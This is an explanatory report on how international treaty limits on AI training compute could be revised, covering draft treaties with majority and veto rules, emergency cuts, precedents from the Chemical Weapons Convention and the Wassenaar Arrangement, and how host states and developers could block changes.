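# Amending international limits on AI training compute when major developers can block changes

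## Limits on training compute and how treaties are changed

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two numbers, and the largest training runs use more than 10^25 FLOP. Researchers and campaigners have proposed an international treaty that would prohibit training runs above a set number of FLOP or require approval for them.

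The companies and laboratories that train large AI models ("developers") work mostly in the United States and China. These countries are therefore the main "host states", meaning states with jurisdiction over major developers or large AI data centres. Because training methods improve, a treaty's compute limit would need frequent revision. A host state that expects a revision to hurt its developers has a reason to block it, and treaty law gives it several ways to do so. Over ten years, the limit's success may depend as much on the rules for changing it as on the number negotiators first choose.

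### Why a fixed limit weakens

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model to a given level of ability with fewer operations, so a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models every year.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a limit of L FLOP permits after t years what a limit of L × g^t FLOP would have permitted when the treaty was signed. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a threefold yearly gain, a developer who stays just inside the limit can, after two years, train a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start, or nine times the limit. After five years, the model could be one that would have needed 243 times the limit. To hold the permitted level of ability steady, the parties would have to divide the limit by three every year, which would bring it down to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP after two years.

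The threefold yearly gain is a rounded estimate with wide uncertainty. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated from models of 2012 to 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. That is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3. The uncertainty compounds over time. After two years at the slowest rate in that range, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow performance that had required 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start; at the fastest rate, it would allow performance that had required 2.8 × 10^25. A treaty that lowered its limit by a fixed formula could therefore make it much too strict or much too loose.

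Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the largest developers, claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is right, a rate of efficiency gains estimated from models up to 2023 is probably too low, though he is describing progress in general and not a measured gain in efficiency.

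None of this means that developers are cheating. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes natural progress in algorithms from deliberate circumvention. If algorithms stay the same, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a limit gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the limit was meant to achieve. Heim and Koessler also note that compute is easy to measure, because it can be calculated from a model's specifications or inferred from data on hardware use. These are the main reasons compute appeals to regulators, and they still hold as algorithms improve, even though a given amount of compute no longer corresponds to a particular level of ability.

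Training compute was only a loose proxy for danger to begin with. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical controls, lists several ways to make a model more capable with little extra training compute. A developer can let a finished model use more computation on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. It can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and achieves comparable ability with far less compute. Or it can fine-tune an existing model on new material, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. Better data and new architectures have a similar effect, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which concludes that compute works best as a first filter to pick out the models that need closer examination. Even *Toward a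 Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of a mechanism for pausing AI development, defends compute thresholds only as a "pragmatic, albeit indirect" measure and expects technical progress to make any fixed figure outdated soon.

Compute limits may need to be lowered or raised, depending on their purpose. A limit meant to cap ability has to fall as algorithms improve, while a threshold meant to single out the most advanced models for approval may have to rise. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross that threshold, and the approving body spends its time on systems that raise no concerns. (The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a full parliamentary procedure.) The same state could therefore want an easy procedure for one kind of revision and a hard one for the other.

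### What treaty law provides by default

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, sets out the general rules for changing treaties. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. The US government does accept many of the provisions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. China joined the Convention in 1997.

Article 39 sets out the basic principle that the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. For treaties with many parties, Article 40 requires that every party be notified of a proposed amendment and gives each a right to take part in negotiating it. Under paragraph 4, the amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it, and the old text continues to apply between that party and those that have joined.

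Suppose twenty states have agreed to a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Eighteen later accept a cut to 10^23, but the two main host states refuse and remain at 10^24. Nearly all training runs large enough to be affected take place in those two states, and few of the eighteen may have even one on their territory. The cut therefore achieves almost nothing, even though no state vetoed it.

Article 41 allows two or more parties to modify the treaty between themselves alone, if the treaty provides for this or does not prohibit it. Where the treaty is silent, the side agreement must leave the other parties' rights and duties intact, and it must not depart from a provision in a way that would defeat the purpose of the treaty as a whole. For a compute limit, the article probably permits only side agreements that tighten it. Two host states could bind each other to a lower limit, since this takes nothing from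 the other parties. An agreement between them to permit larger training runs would work against the treaty's purpose, and the other parties would have good grounds to object.

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing. Article 38 leaves open that a treaty rule may come to bind outside states as customary international law. Custom depends on consistent practice by many states over time, so a specific FLOP limit that is revised every year or two seems unlikely to become custom.

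The rules in Article 40 apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so states may agree in advance to a procedure under which a later decision will bind them even if they vote against it. Many treaties separate amendments, which change the text and usually need each state's acceptance, from adjustments, which change a number or a schedule by a simpler method set out in the treaty. A state that joins such a treaty consents to the procedure before knowing what changes it will produce. The central difficulty is whether the main host states would ever give that kind of consent for compute.

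The Convention defines a treaty as an agreement between states, so a developer cannot sign one, has no vote on its amendment and owes no duty under it. A compute limit reaches a developer only through implementing law, the domestic law through which a state makes companies obey. To change the limit, states must therefore agree on the change, and each state that has developers to regulate must also apply it through its own law. Contracts offer a partial way around this, as in the regime for deep-seabed mining, but the other party to the contract must still be a state or an international body.

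### How a developer can block a change

A developer without a vote can still stop a revision, and it has four ways of doing so.

A major developer can block a change by lobbying its host state's government to vote against it. If every party must agree, that one vote is enough. Under majority voting, the host state needs enough allies to form a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops a change.

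A change can also pass internationally and then stall at home because the host state fails to ratify it or to legislate. A government may even vote for a cut knowing that its legislature will never act on it. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a state from using its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, but this only makes the state answerable to other states and does not bind the developer. Even very modest commitments face this problem. When the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of AI incidents, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report such incidents.

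The third way is exit, in which a state withdraws from the treaty or a developer moves its work to a state that never joined and, under Article 34, is not bound by it. The developer's staff can also stay where they are and rent computing power in a data centre abroad. Governments already treat this as a gap. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent capacity, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The threat to leave will often have the same effect as leaving.

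ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from the leaders' models and methods. If these figures are right, a slowdown among the leaders would also slow their followers, so outsiders would overtake them less quickly than the threat implies. The estimate offers little reassurance about a leading developer relocating, because that developer would take its methods with it.

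Finally, a developer can control the technical information needed for a revision. To decide whether to lower the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the parties need to know how much efficiency has improved, and the best evidence is in developers' unpublished training records. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* notes that it is unclear even how to count FLOP for different kinds of system. A developer that withholds its data, or releases only the part that suits it, can keep a technical committee arguing for years without publicly opposing the revision. Outside evaluators working inside the companies might help, and Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access like that of employees. By the end of 2026 the commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged that developers were falling short of this promise, in part because they had intellectual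 property to protect. That is one observer's reading, but developers would have at least as much reason to protect their intellectual property from international inspectors.

Amendment rules directly affect the host state's vote but only indirectly affect the other obstacles. A treaty could abolish every veto and still fail because a legislature did not act, a data centre opened in a state outside the treaty, or nobody could establish how much the compute limit should change.

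### The default outcome

The default outcome is the rule that applies if the parties reach no decision. It also matters a great deal, because it determines which side has to win votes.

Suppose that forty states decide on changes to a compute limit by a three-quarters majority, so that a proposal needs thirty votes and eleven states can block it. If the existing limit stays in place when a proposal fails, eleven states that prefer a loose limit need only withhold their votes. If training efficiency triples every year, each year of deadlock triples the effective compute that the limit permits. The status quo therefore shifts steadily towards larger capabilities, whereas in most negotiations it favours neither more nor less of the thing at issue.

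Under a second design, the treaty reduces the limit by two-thirds each year unless the parties vote to stop the reductions. The forty states and the voting rule are the same, but the states that want to stop the reductions now need thirty votes, so any eleven that favour a strict limit can keep them going. Under a third design, the limit expires on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, so eleven opponents can end the regime by blocking renewal.

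The same question arises for individual training runs if a treaty requires approval for runs above the limit. The treaty must specify whether a run may go ahead when the approving body cannot agree.

The strictest default is not necessarily the best, because defaults affect which states are willing to be in a treaty as well as the balance of bargaining power among its members. A host state that expects a schedule of automatic cuts to override its objections may refuse to join, or may leave when the cuts begin to hurt.

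### The political position at the end of 2026

No treaty limiting training compute was in force at the end of 2026. The closest things to one were a voluntary accord among American companies and an agreement by the United States and China to hold talks.

In late September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred name for AI. A former member of the US government's committee on foreign investment, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, found nothing in the one-page document that legally requires the signatories to change their behaviour. It states a belief that each company "should" adopt certain controls and audits, and uses "will" only where the companies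 agree to meet regularly about standards.

The arrangement with China is about communication. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which use almost the same words to describe the new dialogue as a forum to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The next exchange is due in November, and incidents have a separate channel. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, he reported an understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no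 written statement from the talks included this understanding.

Few observers expected more. Bharath Reddy, a researcher on technology and geopolitics, argued in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* that restraint is a collective action problem at two levels, since competition keeps both companies and countries from slowing down. He thought incident notification was feasible but limits on capability were unlikely. VOA quotes Trump as opposed to "any form of globalist regulation", which leaves little room for a compute treaty.

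Not all developers oppose limits. By late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, within nine hours of one another. Amodei's plan, published that day, ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence, according to *A six-week pause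 and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026).

These statements fall well short of a request for a binding compute limit. Amodei writes that pacing does not mean halting model training, and he still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's delay let smaller research runs continue. Amodei also argues openly that coordination would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage, which suggests that a developer's view of any particular cut will depend on whether its rivals must make the same one. Still, the statements complicate the usual picture of companies pressing a reluctant government to keep regulation away. In late 2026 several American developers were asking for international coordination and their host state was refusing it, so a treaty that guarded only against lobbying by developers would not have addressed the more immediate obstacle.

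## Draft AI agreements: unanimity and the two-state veto

Researchers and campaigners have drafted several treaties that would limit training compute. They generally expect the limit to be revised as algorithms improve, but they disagree about who should have the power to revise it. Two of the drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. They share much of their wording and set the same limits, but one allows a majority of a fifteen-member council to revise the limits, while the other gives the United States and China a veto each.

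### The proposed limits

The draft with the majority rule is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft with the two vetoes. Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models ("post-training"), because many larger models are already public and cannot be recalled. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP are subject to international monitoring.

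A limit of 10^24 FLOP is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much compute, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Other proposals allow much more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), in a comparison of enforcement measures, lists a limit of 10^25 FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and 10^27 for both Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. Miotti's earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), started at 10^24. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a treaty by Tolga Bilge that prohibits training above 2.5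 × 10^25 FLOP and reserves anything above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory.

| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Lower threshold and its effect |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22: advance report to an agency that can refuse |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22: approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| Miotti (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21: national regulation |
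| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | none listed |
| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^23: joint international laboratory only |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25: licence |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25: licence |

The highest proposed limit is a thousand times the lowest. If training efficiency tripled every year, it would offset that difference in a little over six years. Over that period, the rule for revising the limit matters about as much as the choice between the strictest and loosest proposals.

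The figures are also not quite comparable, because the drafts use different rules for counting operations. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, which leaves open how to count training in the shorter formats that developers commonly use. Article II of the book's draft converts operations to a 16-bit equivalent or takes the raw total, whichever is higher. A new counting rule could loosen or tighten a limit without changing the number, so a treaty that makes the number hard to change should make the definition hard to change too.

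### A council majority

The book's draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Each party has one vote in its Conference. A Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, monitors compliance and proposes technical changes. Most of the power lies with an Executive Council of fifteen states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, and ten others that the Conference elects for two-year terms. Each Council member has one vote, and none has a veto.

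This Council can change the compute limits by majority vote, although the treaty's amendment rules leave room to dispute this. *Article XIV* defines amendments as revisions to "the main body and Articles of the treaty" and reserves them for the parties as a whole. It lets a Council majority approve changes to "specific definitions and implementation methods". Since the figure of 10^24 FLOP is in the main body, a host state could argue that changing it takes an amendment. But *Article IV*, which contains the figure, allows the Secretariat to modify it through the process in Article III. Under that process, the Director-General proposes changes and the Council seeks consensus on them. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of members present and voting decides.

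Part of the host state's argument is still right, because "fundamental revisions" to the purpose of an article require an amendment. Cutting the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP would not change the purpose of Article IV, but raising it to 10^28 arguably would, because a limit that high would prohibit almost nothing. Any dispute about this would go to the Council, which would then be ruling on the extent of its own powers.

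When all fifteen Council members vote, a change needs eight votes. The United States and China have two between them, so to defeat a cut they would have to persuade six other members to vote against it. It would be easier to prevent a vote by staying away, because the quorum is two-thirds of the members, or ten. Six absences are enough, so the two host states would need only four other members to join them. They could end an emergency cut the same way, since it lapses unless the Council approves it, as the next part shows.

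The majority rule also makes the limit easier to raise. If all fifteen members vote, eight votes can raise it for everyone, but exempting a single type of system, such as medical AI, takes ten, because Article IV requires two-thirds of the Council. The higher threshold for the narrower change looks like an oversight, and it would give states that favour a looser limit a reason to seek the broader change.

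A state that loses the vote must comply or leave, and the book's draft sets severe terms for leaving. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any commercial AI data centre would be small enough to keep. After leaving, the state would still be subject to "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

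On paper, these terms make the Council's decisions almost inescapable. They also give a host state a strong reason not to join, because eight other governments could restrict its developers, and it could lose its whole AI industry if it ever refused to comply. The other parties probably could not enforce the terms against the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

### Two vetoes

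Scher and colleagues reduce the Council to two initial members, the United States and China. The Council can decide only if both agree, and each can veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the work of the Secretariat. If they disagree about a lasting change to the limit, the existing limit stays in force.

Only the same two states, the United States and China, need to agree to an amendment. The Council must send a proposed amendment to all the parties with an explanation, but the amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the Council can ignore. The two states could therefore rewrite the treaty for every other member. The Vienna Convention permits this, though a government without a seat on the Council might find it hard to defend at home.

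The draft by Scher and colleagues is much easier to amend than the book's draft. Under the book's draft, any party can block an amendment, but no single state can block a change to the compute limit. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, two states alone decide both amendments and changes to the limit.

The Council may admit further members, and each would have a veto. Suppose each member independently has an 80% chance of accepting a cut. Two members would both accept it 64% of the time, and five would all accept it only 33% of the time. Real governments do not decide independently, but the example shows how adding members to make such a council more representative can make cuts harder to adopt.

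The drafts also differ on individual training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. In the book's draft, a run may go ahead if the agency has not responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. Scher and colleagues require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the facility, and either may refuse.

This second rule gives each state a way to tighten the limit without the other's consent. If China wanted a limit of 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the United States vetoed the change, Chinese inspectors could refuse every run between 3 × 10^23 and 10^24. The United States could do the same to China. Inspectors must check that a run uses only approved techniques, and one could argue that they may not refuse a run for its size alone, but the draft does not list the permitted grounds for refusal. Each state would probably retaliate by blocking the other's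 runs until hardly any took place above 10^22.

### An emergency cut, day by day

In an emergency, both drafts let the Director-General change the FLOP limits immediately if "inaction poses a security risk". A sudden improvement in algorithms could create such a risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of average progress. Both drafts also restrict research into better algorithms, partly to make such jumps rarer.

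Suppose that, under the two-veto draft, the Technical Body tests several models trained below the limit and finds that a new method achieves the usual results with less than a third of the usual operations.

On day 1, the Director-General cuts the limit from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The cut takes effect immediately, without a vote. A developer that was about to start a run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP must now wait, if its host state can enforce the new limit. If the state's legislature has written "10^24 FLOP" into a statute, the cut may well expire before anyone can apply it to a company.

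From day 2 to day 30, the cut remains in force while the two governments discuss it. It is unclear whether one of them could end it early. A general clause gives each Council member a veto over the Technical Body's decisions, which suggests that it could. The emergency clause, however, provides that changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the veto only for the period afterward, which suggests that it could not. The second reading makes more sense, because an emergency power that either government could cancel overnight would be of little use. Neither government can dismiss the Director-General alone.

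From day 31, the cut stays in force only if both states have approved it. Either state can end it by vetoing it or by doing nothing. If either does, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP and the developer begins its run a month late. By comparison, Anthropic's voluntary delay at the end of 2026 was to last at least six weeks.

The Director-General might then try to issue the same cut again. The draft has no rule against this, and repeated monthly cuts would amount to a permanent one. A state that had just refused to approve the cut would object that reissuing it made the state's veto worthless, and it could later refuse to reappoint the Director-General.

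Under the book's draft, the first thirty days would be much the same, but the cut would then stay in force if a majority of the Council had voted for it, whether or not the United States and China agreed.

Neither draft restricts the emergency power to lowering the limit. A Director-General could raise it for thirty days, perhaps because a state outside the treaty was catching up and the parties wanted to stay ahead. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, and restoring the old limit on day 31 would not undo that run. A temporary cut would only delay developers, so there is a good case for allowing cuts but not increases.

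### The case for the veto

Scher and colleagues defend the two vetoes mainly by pointing to power. They argue that no agreement can work without the United States and China, the two main host states, and that its rules should reflect this. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

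They also argue that a small Council can act quickly because fewer governments have to agree to a change. In their view, requiring consensus makes it harder for short-term pressure to loosen the limits, and a review by the Council guards against "overzealous actors" who might impose restrictions with little benefit.

The argument from power explains well why the two states would demand a veto, but it does not show that the limit would work once they had it. Two governments can decide faster than fifteen when they agree, but these two have jurisdiction over most of the developers that a cut would hurt. A cut might also hurt one state less than the other, because the state with more efficient training methods can do more under a low limit.

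How much harm the veto does depends on how worried the two governments are. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they wrote the treaty for a time when both are. If both governments believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, they would presumably approve most cuts, and the veto would do little harm. The veto matters more if they accept the danger in general but disagree about a particular cut, because the draft always favours the state that wants no change. The drafters could instead have reversed the default, as the UN Security Council did in its sanctions on Iran, by keeping an emergency cut in force until both states agreed to lift it.

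A state might also veto a cut in good faith because it doubts that anyone could enforce it. That objection would be reasonable if the state expected a rival to cheat and could not check, since a lower limit can be broken by a smaller facility. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with the power of about 10,000 H100s, mainly from their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. That figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. A hundred H100s fit in a twelve-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, they would need almost four months to reach 10^24 FLOP but only five weeks to reach 3 × 10^23.

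### The ninety-day rule and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Amendments to the book's draft can follow two routes under Article XIV. Normally, a third of the parties must agree to consider a proposal, and then every party must accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the proposal, however, it counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under this second route, a government cannot block an amendment by failing to respond, but a single rejection still blocks it.

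The rule closely follows the wording of Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 parties. But the Convention applies its ninety-day rule only to technical and administrative changes to the annexes, including the schedules of controlled chemicals. Amendments to the Convention itself go to a special conference, where a majority of all the parties must vote in favour and none may vote against.

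An objection also has a much weaker effect under the Convention. It sends the proposed change to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, where every party has a vote. The Conference tries to reach consensus, but if it has not done so after 24 hours, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The result binds all parties, including the objector. If all 193 voted, adopting a change would take 129 votes and blocking it would take 65.

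The parties used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules. The Soviet Union had developed these agents, and in March 2018 one poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. That October, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of the chemicals to Schedule 1, which has the strictest controls. The Convention's Executive Council recommended the change in January 2019. Russia, which had made a rival proposal, objected within the 90 days, so the matter went to the Conference.

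In November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, after Russia had dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its proposal. The changes, the first made to the schedules, came into force in June 2020. Russia's objection delayed the original proposal by several months but did not stop it, and the possibility of a two-thirds vote probably made compromise more attractive.

Under the AI draft, Russia's objection would have blocked the change. The draft copies the Convention's ninety-day period for objections but omits the vote that follows an objection, so a change can then pass only if every party accepts it, including the objector. The draft already provides an easier route for technical changes through the Council, although the rule could be read as covering them too, as it does in the Convention.

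The gap matters little for the compute limits themselves, because a Council majority can change them. It does matter for the voting rules, which only an amendment can change. If six Council members began to boycott meetings, the other parties could not lower the quorum without the consent of all six.

Scher and colleagues also suggest that their draft could adopt Article XV's distinction between amendments and technical changes. The distinction alone would not help much, since the United States and China would still have a veto over both. The Conference vote protected the Novichok proposal from a single objector.

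The Novichok case was also easier than a cut in a compute limit would be, because these agents have no significant commercial use and no industry stood to lose from the decision. The process was slow, taking about twenty months from the first proposal to the new schedules. If training efficiency tripled every year, a fixed compute limit would allow about six times as much effective compute by the end of such a period. A procedure like this could work as a fallback after an emergency cut, but only if the cut stayed in force while the parties argued.

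### Reviews without a voting rule

Miotti's treaty recognises that its limits will have to change but contains no method for changing them. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit of 10^24 FLOP. The treaty has no voting rule for these meetings, no statement that their conclusions are binding, and no article on amendments. The general rule of the Vienna Convention would therefore apply, so a cut to the limit would bind only the states that accepted it.

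The treaty envisages an international agency that could adjust both thresholds, and lift the main one if it finds compelling evidence that it can build and control human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create the agency. They would have to settle later who controls it and how it votes, when a host state would know much better which arrangements it preferred. The treaty comes into force after two ratifications, so it could begin without any host state. Any party may leave with six months' notice.

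Scholefield and colleagues find wide agreement that compute thresholds need regular revision, but not on how often. Miotti's annual review is at the slow end, while Heim and Koessler, whom they cite, suggest revisions as often as every couple of months. The domestic rules that Scholefield and colleagues review all give the task to a single authority: the EU's AI Office, the US Secretary of Commerce under a 2023 executive order, and a state agency in a Californian bill that the governor vetoed. This is hard to copy in a treaty, because host states have no shared higher authority to which they could delegate the decision.

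The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend relies less on its compute threshold. The threshold determines which models need an audit, and a network of national AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, can pause development if the risks are unacceptable. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage, at least if it is too low, because the auditors can still approve a harmless model. The dispute then moves to the auditors, since a host state that would have voted against a lower limit may press its own institute not to support a pause.

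### Expiry and relaxation

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but the accompanying paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. These include a research field with years of success in aligning AI systems (making their goals match what people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The treaty text doesn't require the restrictions to end when these conditions are met. The Council decides whether to lift them, so either the United States or China can keep them in place after the other has concluded that they are no longer needed.

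Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this problem for an agreement between China and NATO members. He looked at eight earlier treaties or groups of treaties, mostly on weapons, and found none that set specific conditions for its own end. Most had rules for a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

He then compared several possible conditions for raising a compute limit. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is a better measure of the danger but harder to prove. A long period without serious AI incidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about more powerful systems, and a group that wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. Developers would try to meet whatever condition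 the treaty set, whether or not doing so made AI safer.

An expert council could judge when it was safe to go on, but governments might disagree with the experts about how much weight to give unemployment, misuse or loss of control. Finke also expects governments to see a binding expert verdict as a limit on their sovereignty. If the treaty made one country's participation in a shared global AI project a condition of ending the restrictions, that country could prolong them by staying out.

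Finke recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, and the parties would set up an organisation at the start to propose conditions for raising the limit. If they had not settled the conditions by then, they could agree to extend the agreement for two more years or terminate it. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as it had taken to build the fastest-built leading AI data centre. This would give the parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

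The proposal does not specify what happens if the parties agree on neither conditions nor an extension. The agreement "should end after 5 years", so it would presumably expire. One state could then end the limit by refusing every proposal, whereas under the draft by Scher and colleagues a refusal keeps the limit in force. Finke points out that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its final years preparing to expand, and that the deadline would give lobbyists a date to work towards.

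His scheme also deals mainly with loosening the limit. He accepts that AI would keep improving under a fixed compute limit, but the recommendation includes no procedure for lowering it. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the effective compute allowed under the limit would have grown about 2,200-fold by the end of a two-year extension. That is a far larger increase than most governments would have been willing to propose, and it would have happened before the parties met to discuss relaxing the limit.

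If unanimous agreement on the conditions seems too unlikely, Finke suggests the treaty could name a subset of signatories whose agreement is enough. This would stop a small state from holding up the rest, but it would not solve the problem of the main host states. If the subset included both the United States and China, each would keep its veto. If it left one of them out, that country would have little reason to sign, and if it did sign, it could claim extraordinary circumstances and be out of the treaty four months later.

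## The Wassenaar Arrangement: chip export controls by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement gives each of its 42 participating states a veto, whereas Scher and colleagues would give two states a veto over changes to a compute limit. The arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its control lists include advanced electronics and chipmaking tools. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its veto to keep important new technologies off the lists. Other participants have responded by adopting similar controls outside the arrangement.

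### How the arrangement works

During the Cold War, Western states used a committee called CoCom to restrict sales of technology to the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members closed it in March 1994 because, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), its East-West focus no longer suited the risks. They admitted Russia to the talks on a successor in 1995, and 33 states approved the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) confirms that Russia was still a participant in December 2025. China is not a participant.

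The arrangement is not a treaty and does not legally bind its participants. Its founding text makes each export decision the "sole responsibility of each Participating State", so one state may approve a sale that another has refused. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a state that approves a sale must notify the others within 60 days if one of them refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years. The lists apply to companies only through national laws that require a licence to export the goods.

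Technical experts from the participating states review the lists, and a plenary meeting each December decides the year's changes. Every decision requires consensus, so any single state can block a change. If a proposal fails, the old list stays in place.

### What Russia blocked and what it accepted

Russia has consistently vetoed additions to the lists since 2022, according to the law firm Akin in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025). The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites Russia's behaviour as the reason the export control regimes made few changes in 2024. Both accounts come from one side of the dispute. Outsiders cannot check who objected to which proposal or why, because the arrangement keeps its deliberations confidential (WTO, *International export regulations and controls*).

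The arrangement kept working in part. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, found that the regimes that include Russia had trouble agreeing on new list categories, chairs and joint statements but still made incremental updates. In 2025 the Wassenaar participants revised entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, among others, and removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

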